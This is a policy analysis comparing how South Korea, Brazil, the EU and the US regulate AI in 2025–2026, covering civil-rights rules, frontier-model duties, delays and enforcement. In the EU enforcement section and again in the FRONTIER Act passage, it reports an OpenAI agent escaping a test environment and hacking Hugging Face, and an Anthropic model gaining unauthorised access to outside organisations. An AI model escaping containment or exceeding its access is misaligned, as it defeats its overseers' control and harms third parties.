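The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, a tiny fraction of the EU's limits. Under both halves of the Act, the ministry can fine a company for managing risks badly only if the company disobeys an order to improve.

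### What South Korea has enforced so far

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government has yet to enforce it. In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to impose fines for at least a year. By January, officials were also promising not to investigate companies during that time.

South Korean officials expected the rules to affect few companies. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported the ministry's view that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the frontier-risk duties. Outside estimates already put a few models above 10^26 operations, so the ministry was presumably relying on the other criteria. The ministry also believed that no service in South Korea counted as high-impact, because it reserved that category for fully automated systems, though self-driving vehicles might qualify later.

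This reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's mention of hiring and loans. A tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review is high-risk in the EU, but under the ministry's January interpretation it would fall outside the Korean rules because a person makes the final decision. In August, the Korean lawyer Lee (2026) took a broader view in *Our Company Must Draw an "AI Map"*, advising closer checks wherever AI significantly influences such decisions. He added that a company doesn't become a regulated operator merely by using AI for its internal work. A supermarket that bought the tool to choose its staff might therefore have no duties, even if the supplier did.

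When the Act took effect, Minbyun, an association of human-rights lawyers, and other civil-society groups complained about this kind of gap. They pointed out that the Act protects "users", who may be the banks or hospitals that operate a system rather than the people it is used to assess. They also criticised the lack of bans and the loophole for systems with some human involvement. In an earlier report, APC (2025), Korean activists raised concerns about privacy and consent in AI systems used to detect welfare fraud and called for proper safeguards.

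Two other critics wanted different changes. Yang (2025), writing for a state research institute on social policy, judged in *The Content of Korea's AI Basic Act and Its Limits in Social Security* that the Act mixes a European emphasis on rights with an American emphasis on industry, and leans towards industry. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, criticised both sets of rules. It proposed replacing the compute threshold with tests of AI systems after release, and the paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable results.

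Companies have been most concerned about a third set of rules, on telling users about AI and labelling what it produces. By September, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online questions, of which 212 (46 percent) were about transparency, according to *Interpretive Gaps Throughout the AI Basic Act* (Cho, 2026). Companies were also confused about what counted as high-impact. In November, *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (Kim, 2026) reported a lawyer's warning that the Act still lacked adequate procedures for compensating people harmed by AI.

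The ministry's spending plans for 2027 favored the Act's promotional side, with more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 (Park, 2026, *Safety Budget 224 Times Smaller*).

South Korean lawmakers have already proposed separate bills to strengthen the law's frontier-risk rules and its civil-rights protections. Ahn (2026), in *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels*, counted nine amendment bills in six weeks. One, led by a member of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security. Another, led by a member of the left-wing Progressive Party, would classify software that assigns and manages workers as high-impact. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government in December to extend the grace period beyond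 January 2027, arguing that companies still lacked detailed criteria (Kim (2026), *Employers Seek a Longer Grace Period*).

### Brazil's bill 2338/2023

Brazil's bill began as a rights bill. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, based on a draft by a committee of legal experts. It proposed giving people the right to know when they were dealing with AI, to receive an explanation of decisions that significantly affected them, and to contest those decisions. Canada's AIDA included none of these rights. Brazil's original bill contained little on general-purpose AI beyond requiring its suppliers to consider intended uses when they assessed risk.

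Brazil's Senate expanded the duties for general-purpose AI before passing the bill on 10 December 2024. The bill requires developers to assess their systems' risks. If a system poses systemic risk, they also have to test it, manage foreseeable risks, record those they can't remove and publish a summary of the training data before selling it.

The Brazilian Senate's text defines systemic risk by its effects on individual and social rights. A specialist in biological weapons would therefore have to argue that these weapons threaten such rights, perhaps the right to life. In the EU, by contrast, campaigners had to argue that discrimination counted as a systemic risk. The Brazilian bill combines civil-rights protections with frontier-risk rules by describing frontier risk in terms of rights, which may leave regulators with little guidance on dangerous capabilities.

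Senators weakened the civil-rights provisions while adding these duties. They made the initial risk assessment optional for most other systems, and limited the rights to explanation and human review to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and public services. Shortly before the vote, the bill's rapporteur, the senator responsible for its text, removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list to win over right-wing members. There is no sign that anyone got stricter model rules in return for this change.

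The Chamber of Deputies has been slower. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026 until he could reach an agreement with the Senate. He had reason to want one, because the Senate makes the final decision on the Chamber's changes. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reports that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. In late August, during an election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described him as the rapporteur. The Chamber does not appear to have voted since.

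The delay has explanations besides the combination of agendas. The Senate's version would make developers pay for copyrighted works used in training, which technology companies oppose. Ribeiro has tried to keep the package from growing further. He supported tax incentives for data centres but refused to put them in the AI bill, according to *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026).

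Meanwhile, some of the rights are advancing separately. In June a Chamber committee approved a consumer bill with a right to human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). Committee approval is an early stage, so it doesn't show that a narrower bill would pass sooner.

### How the three laws compare

| | Canada | South Korea | Brazil |
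|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Died in committee, January 2025 | Passed December 2024; in force January 2026 | Passed the Senate December 2024; awaiting the Chamber |
| Civil-rights half | Amendments made it clearer, but it created no individual rights | Optional rights assessments; in January 2026 the ministry thought no domestic service was covered | Senate narrowed the rights and made most risk assessments optional |
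| Frontier-risk half | Broad general-purpose duties proposed late; no compute threshold | Threshold of 10^26 operations plus other criteria; in January 2026 the ministry thought no model was covered | Senate added duties for systemic risk, defined through rights |
| Enforcement | None | No investigations or fines until at least January 2027 | None; proposed fines of up to 50 million reais per violation |

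Of the three countries, South Korea best fits the argument that combining civil-rights protections with frontier-risk rules can win votes, but the popular part of its law was probably support for industry. Legislators didn't need to trade one set of rules for the other when the same law also supported data centres. The resulting law requires little of companies in either area.

None of the three countries had a dispute over frontier models like the one that nearly stopped the EU AI Act. France and Germany had national developers to protect, whereas South Korea set its threshold too high to affect any Korean model. Hiring software, lending and social media involve many more domestic companies than frontier models do. That may be why Brazilian senators found it easier to add duties for the largest models than to keep the original protections for people affected by smaller ones.

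## The EU delays its high-risk rules and keeps its model rules, 2025 to 2026

The European Union began to amend its AI Act, which the Canadian, South Korean and Brazilian drafts resemble, before most of the Act had taken effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The proposal kept the original timetable for the rules already in force for general-purpose models.

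### From proposal to law

The Commission at first wanted a flexible new start date for the high-risk rules. According to a record of its answers to national governments, held by the Council of the EU, the date would have depended on when the Commission decided that companies had "adequate" support, such as technical standards and guidelines. The rules would have started six months after that decision for listed uses and a year after it for regulated products. If the Commission never made the decision, they would have started on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

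Legislators turned those two backstop dates into fixed start dates. Companies gained certainty about when the rules would apply, but the rules could no longer start earlier if the standards were ready sooner.

The Parliament voted for its own amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators hoped for a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they could not agree on AI in products that EU safety law already covers. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions and 64 members not voting. The original Act had passed by 523 votes to 46, so the amendments received 100 fewer votes in favour but only 11 more against.

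The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for hiring software would have started.

### What moved and what stayed

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
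| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two new bans on sexual imagery | None | 2 December 2026 |

The 16-month delay for listed uses postpones nearly all the duties in the earlier example of a supermarket that buys a tool to rank job applicants. Until the delay ends, the software company does not have to test the tool for accuracy or check its data for bias. Nor does the supermarket have to assign trained staff to oversee the tool or tell applicants about it, and a city council that uses the same tool does not have to assess its impact on fundamental rights.

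It is less certain when a rejected applicant's right to an explanation takes effect. The right is in a different chapter of the Act, whose start date legislators left at 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems will not apply until December 2027. A court might have to decide whether the right has any effect before then.

For some tools the delay will last much longer than 16 months. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system on the market before the new start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union text, selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If the software company launches its tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling the tool to supermarkets indefinitely without meeting the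 high-risk requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but a tool launched in November 2027 would have been too late to qualify.

Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An unchanged hiring tool that only private employers use has no deadline.

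### Whether missing standards explain the delay

The official reason for the delay is that companies lacked technical standards. A standard turns a general duty, such as checking data for bias, into specific tests and records. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. The bodies missed the August 2025 deadline and were still writing the standards when the Commission proposed the delay. Standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied with the high-risk rules without them, but they would have had to guess what inspectors would accept. In many countries, companies also would not have known who the inspectors were, because most governments were late to name a national contact point.

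This was a real problem and not just a pretext. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that wanted to keep the Act's protections, also found slow progress on standards and guidelines. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had earlier opposed a delay but insisted that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place. Her later support for a delay is at least consistent with that condition.

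Model developers were better off because their Code of Practice, though late, arrived before their duties began. The Act's transparency rules, which require companies to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, also had a code of practice. They took effect on 2 August 2026, with four extra months for older systems to add machine-readable marks. Both sets of rules kept their planned start dates, while the EU delayed the high-risk rules, which had no usable guide.

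The explanation works less well for the duties of organisations that use AI. A supermarket can tell job applicants that software ranked them without an engineering standard or a supplier's manual. A city council could use a good questionnaire, which the AI Office has to provide anyway, to describe who a tool might harm and what the council would do about it. Legislators could have let these duties start on time and postponed only the technical requirements. They would still have needed to settle which systems counted as high-risk, and organisations using AI would have had little documentation from suppliers.

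The Commission could also have written its own specifications instead of postponing the rules, since the Act allows this when standards are late. The amending law lists these specifications among the things that were delayed. The missing standards made the old date awkward, but they only partly explain why officials moved it.

### Competitiveness, lobbying and the number of companies

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, puts more weight on the economy and presents the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. It traces the amendments to reports on the European economy by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, two former Italian prime ministers, and to a 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals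 and defence.

That campaign makes it unlikely that the high-risk rules were delayed because they shared a law with frontier rules. Legislators were weakening laws unrelated to frontier AI, and a separate statute on hiring and credit software would have been an obvious candidate for loosening. But competitiveness can't by itself explain why only the high-risk rules were delayed, because developers of general-purpose models made the same argument.

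In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the model duties began the next month. In November, it proposed delaying only the high-risk rules. Industry groups had also asked for a higher training-compute threshold for systemic risk, but the proposal left it at 10^25 FLOP, and none of the adopted amendment's 47 recitals mentions changing it. A threshold of 10^26, the figure in Biden's order, would have exempted the model in the hiring example from the systemic-risk duties.

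This refusal is weaker evidence of resolve than it looks, because the Commission can raise the threshold later without amending the Act. But companies lobbied against both the high-risk rules and the model rules, and the EU delayed only the high-risk rules, so lobbying alone doesn't explain the difference.

The number of companies affected is probably a bigger reason why the EU delayed the high-risk rules and kept the model rules. The high-risk rules would bind suppliers and users of AI in every member state, in hiring, banking, education, health insurance and many other fields. Most of those companies are European, and many are small. The amendments reflect this by extending concessions for small companies, such as simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, to somewhat larger ones. The rules on systemic risk bind only a few developers, most of them American, so a government that wanted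 to help its own businesses had much more to gain from delaying the high-risk rules.

Timing also helped the model rules, which already applied when the Commission made its proposal. Companies had appointed staff and written safety frameworks to comply, so suspending these rules would have been harder to defend as simplification than postponing the high-risk rules, which companies had yet to meet.

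Governments could justify delaying the high-risk rules because the standards for them were not ready, and concerns about competitiveness made them willing to do so. The model rules stayed in place because they already applied, had an accompanying code of practice and affected few European companies. Nothing known about the talks suggests that anyone offered to keep the model rules in exchange for the delay, and the dispute that held up the deal in April was about regulated products.

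### What the amendments added

Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules but kept nearly all of their content, and they rejected several of the Commission's proposed changes. Shortly before the proposal, more than 120 civil-society groups had warned that the Commission's wider plans for digital law amounted to the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. That description is too strong for what happened to the AI Act.

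Some companies sell AI for a listed use, such as hiring, but conclude that their product is not high-risk. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these companies to enter the product in a public EU database. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form. The Commission also wanted to drop the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. Legislators instead weakened the duty, so companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

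The law also adds bans on "nudifier" tools, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the nudifier ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

A company breaks these bans by selling either a system whose purpose is to make such images, or a general image generator that lacks reasonable safety measures and that users can easily and repeatedly get to make them. Suitable measures include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and correcting misuse that people report. A user breaks the bans only by trying to make the prohibited images.

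Developers use many of the same techniques to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. The nudifier ban is a civil-rights provision that works like a frontier-risk provision, because it holds developers responsible for what customers could foreseeably do with their products. The ban has no compute threshold, so it also applies to small image generators that the systemic-risk rules would not cover.

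Another amendment makes it easier to look for discrimination. To check whether a hiring tool rejects too many Black applicants, someone has to know which applicants are Black, but EU data-protection law tightly restricts the use of data on race, religion and health. The original Act made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models.

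The supermarket could therefore itself compare results by ethnic group, and the model's developer could use such data to test for bias before anyone built a hiring tool. Both would have to show that other data would not suffice, restrict access, keep the data from outsiders and delete them afterwards. Legislators also tightened the Commission's draft by allowing such processing only where "strictly" necessary. Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias, so until December 2027 companies have wider permission to check a hiring tool for discrimination, but the AI Act does not require them to do so.

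The amendments to Article 77 could help or hinder civil-rights enforcement. They require national bodies that enforce equality law to request documents required by the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. An equality body may find this easier than arguing with a software supplier. But it won't help in a country whose surveillance authority has no staff, though the equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws.

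### The AI Liability Directive

A separate civil-rights measure fared worse than the high-risk rules. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing over harm from AI. It would have let courts order the supplier or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

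The disclosure rule would have mattered most to the rejected job applicant. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts may be in the supplier's test results, which the applicant has never seen.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Governments had shown little enthusiasm for the proposal, and some members of the Parliament thought it premature. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on it, wanted to continue. A revised law on defective products, which covers software, fills part of the gap for products sold after 9 December 2026. It deals with injury, property damage and lost data, but discrimination alone does not make a company liable under it.

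The directive contained no rules on frontier models, so such rules can't have caused its withdrawal. The withdrawal counts against the idea that civil-rights measures do better when legislators keep them separate from frontier-model rules. The comparison with the high-risk rules is imperfect, however, because the directive was only a proposal. The Commission could withdraw it without a vote, whereas postponing the high-risk rules took seven months and a majority in both the Parliament and the Council. The high-risk rules were better protected because they were already law, and they would have had that protection even if the same law had not covered frontier models.

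### Enforcement against model developers

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties of model developers. It can now demand information, test models, impose fines and order companies to reduce risks (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The AI Office already had incidents to investigate. In July, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

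The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests are more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He says that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

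Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies also got questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

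On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

By October the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

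The case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that this exemption puts the tests outside the office's authority. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies never intended to test their models on Hugging Face or anyone else. If the lawyers are right, the Act's frontier-risk provisions have a serious gap, because a model capable of escaping can do harm before its developer sells it. The office could still ask whether the developer adequately protects the models it already has on the market.

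The AI Office has a small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number who work on AI safety at 40. In October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and staffing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. By early December the office had not announced a fine or an order to restrict a model.

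Virkkunen did not include discrimination in her list of subjects. Yet the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights", along with weapons and loss of control, among the large-scale harms that developers of the most capable models must address. The Code of Practice allows a developer to decide that bias is not a systemic risk, but the office could ask how the developer reached that decision. The office had good reason to begin with security after two hacks in one summer. But CDT Europe had feared this order of priorities when it criticised the Code's first draft. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe now has a formal way to raise the point. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum elected her as one of its two co-chairs in November.

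### Enforcement of the bans

The original bans had applied for 18 months when Euractiv described the August 2026 requests to model developers as the EU's first step to enforce the Act. The Commission had therefore taken no formal action under the bans. National authorities can act on their own, and some companies presumably withdrew or changed products to comply, which would leave no public case.

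Enforcement of the bans is now split between the AI Office, the EU's data-protection supervisor and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems whose supplier also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The data-protection supervisor covers EU institutions. National authorities cover everyone else, and they remain responsible for police, border and court systems even when the supplier also made the model. The AI Office has opened an online complaint tool, but only for the systems it supervises, so a complaint about facial recognition by police has to go to a national authority.

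The amendments expanded the AI Office's role and let it inspect premises and impose daily penalties. The office therefore has to both investigate escaped AI agents and decide complaints about discriminatory chatbots. When a national authority asks it to act on a system under the office's supervision, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Legislators asked the Commission to give the office enough staff, but only in a non-binding recital.

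The bans on nudifiers and child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. A complaint about Grok would go to the AI Office, because xAI made both the chatbot and its model. A complaint about a small nudifier app built on another company's model would go to a national authority, if the country has one ready to handle complaints.

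## US federal proposals separate the agendas, December 2025 to December 2026

While the EU kept both agendas in one statute, US federal officials and legislators mostly handled them separately after Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models contained no civil-rights provisions. Members of Congress wrote several bills on frontier AI, and two Democrats sponsored a bill on civil rights alone. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, complicated the politics of both agendas.

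### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so this one targeted them indirectly. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told two presidential advisers to draft a bill that would replace state AI laws with a single federal policy.

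Trump singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results. He also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".

The hiring software in the opening example, which passed white applicants more often than Black applicants, shows the difficulty with this argument. If the gap reflected real differences in qualifications, narrowing it might make the rankings less accurate. But if the software had learned the gap from biased hiring decisions, correcting it would make them more accurate. It is also hard to say what would make a ranking truthful, because a ranking is a prediction about how people will perform.

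The advisers' bill was supposed to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. That list did not include discrimination by private employers or frontier safety, so the order put state laws on both subjects at risk, whether or not a state had combined them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that for months the White House dismissed national security concerns about AI and dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. He dates the change in its approach to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

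### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order deals with protecting government computers. It also sets up a clearinghouse, run with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer, to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create two things. One was a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects secret government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

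The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The framework is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

For example, a developer planning to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October could let the government access it from 1 September. Officials could test the model and suggest other partners, but the order would not let them stop the developer from going ahead on 1 October. Section 3 says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

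| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| How officials identify models | Training-compute thresholds, until Commerce set other conditions | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| What developers must do | Report training runs, security measures and test results | Nothing; access is voluntary |
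| Who leads | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Civil rights | Tasks on hiring, housing, health, benefits and criminal justice, and safeguards for agencies' own AI | None |

Testing what a model can do avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. The model in the earlier hiring example fell below Biden's threshold, but Trump's order could cover it if it were good enough at hacking. But a model that could help design a pathogen and was poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the tests are secret, a developer also can't work out in advance whether its model is covered, which it could do under a compute threshold.

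The order contains nothing on discrimination, privacy or unfair decisions. For example, it directs officials to help community banks get better cybersecurity tools, which may protect a customer's account from thieves, but it does nothing for a customer whose loan application the bank's software wrongly rejects.

Trump left out compulsory reporting and narrowed the subject to cybersecurity, even with no civil-rights provisions involved. This supports the view that the reporting duty was at risk regardless of what else Biden's order contained.

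The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Companies may hesitate to refuse a government that buys their products and could regulate them in other ways, but outsiders can't judge how much pressure the companies are under without seeing the framework.

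The White House has since gone beyond cybersecurity. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that on 29 September Trump made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the government's preferred term for AI, and that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. The White House's SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Biden's order had not required outside audits.

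### Senator Budd's defence of CAISI

The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that replaced Biden's AI Safety Institute. It gives the centre's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role, through its director. A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and to publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on published tests. CAISI had also shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

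Budd supported the NSA's involvement and agreed that some information could help adversaries, but he objected to secrecy as the general rule. Results that only officials and developers see can still lead to better safeguards, but legislators and customers can't use them to check whether a developer has been careful.

The letter also shows how the politics of frontier testing had changed since Senator Cruz attacked the AI Safety Institute in 2024. Budd defended the institute's successor entirely in terms of research, security and competition with China. The new name and mission probably made that easier for a Republican.

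### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft required audits of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

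According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft was broader in some ways and narrower in others than the state frontier laws it would have displaced. It covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, while the states use a revenue test only to identify large developers, which have extra duties. The state laws count deaths, injuries or property damage as a catastrophe only if they come from a single incident. The federal draft had no such limit, so harm from a series of smaller attacks might have counted. It would also have required developers to report some incidents that hadn't yet hurt anyone, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

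The draft covered many subjects but did not combine civil-rights protections with frontier-risk rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists provisions on cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centres, many of them taken from other bipartisan bills. One provision would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis, which Congress had failed to do in 2024.

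Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the draft ignored algorithmic discrimination. The preemption clause made that omission more serious. DLA Piper notes that the clause exempted state laws that apply after a model's release and laws of general applicability. A state could still have punished an employer for using a biased hiring tool. But the clause might have suspended, for three years, a state law requiring developers to check the underlying model for bias before release, and no federal duty would have replaced it.

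The people most interested in frontier rules were also dissatisfied. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock called it the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Tech Times reported that trade unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

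Obernolte and Trahan responded quickly, introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the act as the draft's "frontier-oversight core". Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

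Under the bill, the largest developers would publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause. *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, calling the result "meaningfully better" than the draft. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

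Supporters on the right liked the bill's narrow scope. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, made a similar point in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Civil-rights provisions on hiring, lending or housing would have covered many more companies and removed this selling point. These statements are better evidence for separating the agendas than any complaint about left-wing ideas, because the speakers were explaining why they supported a bill.

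Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, pushed for a September markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The House does not appear to have voted on the bill.

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act so it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Hashim and colleagues report the two are still talking. The timing suggests preemption mattered to him, but he may have had other reasons.

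### The proposals of late 2026

By autumn, many AI bills were competing in Congress. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens that would regulate the industry or help it grow. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

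Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September from safety, consumer and good-government groups. The groups asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Signatories included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

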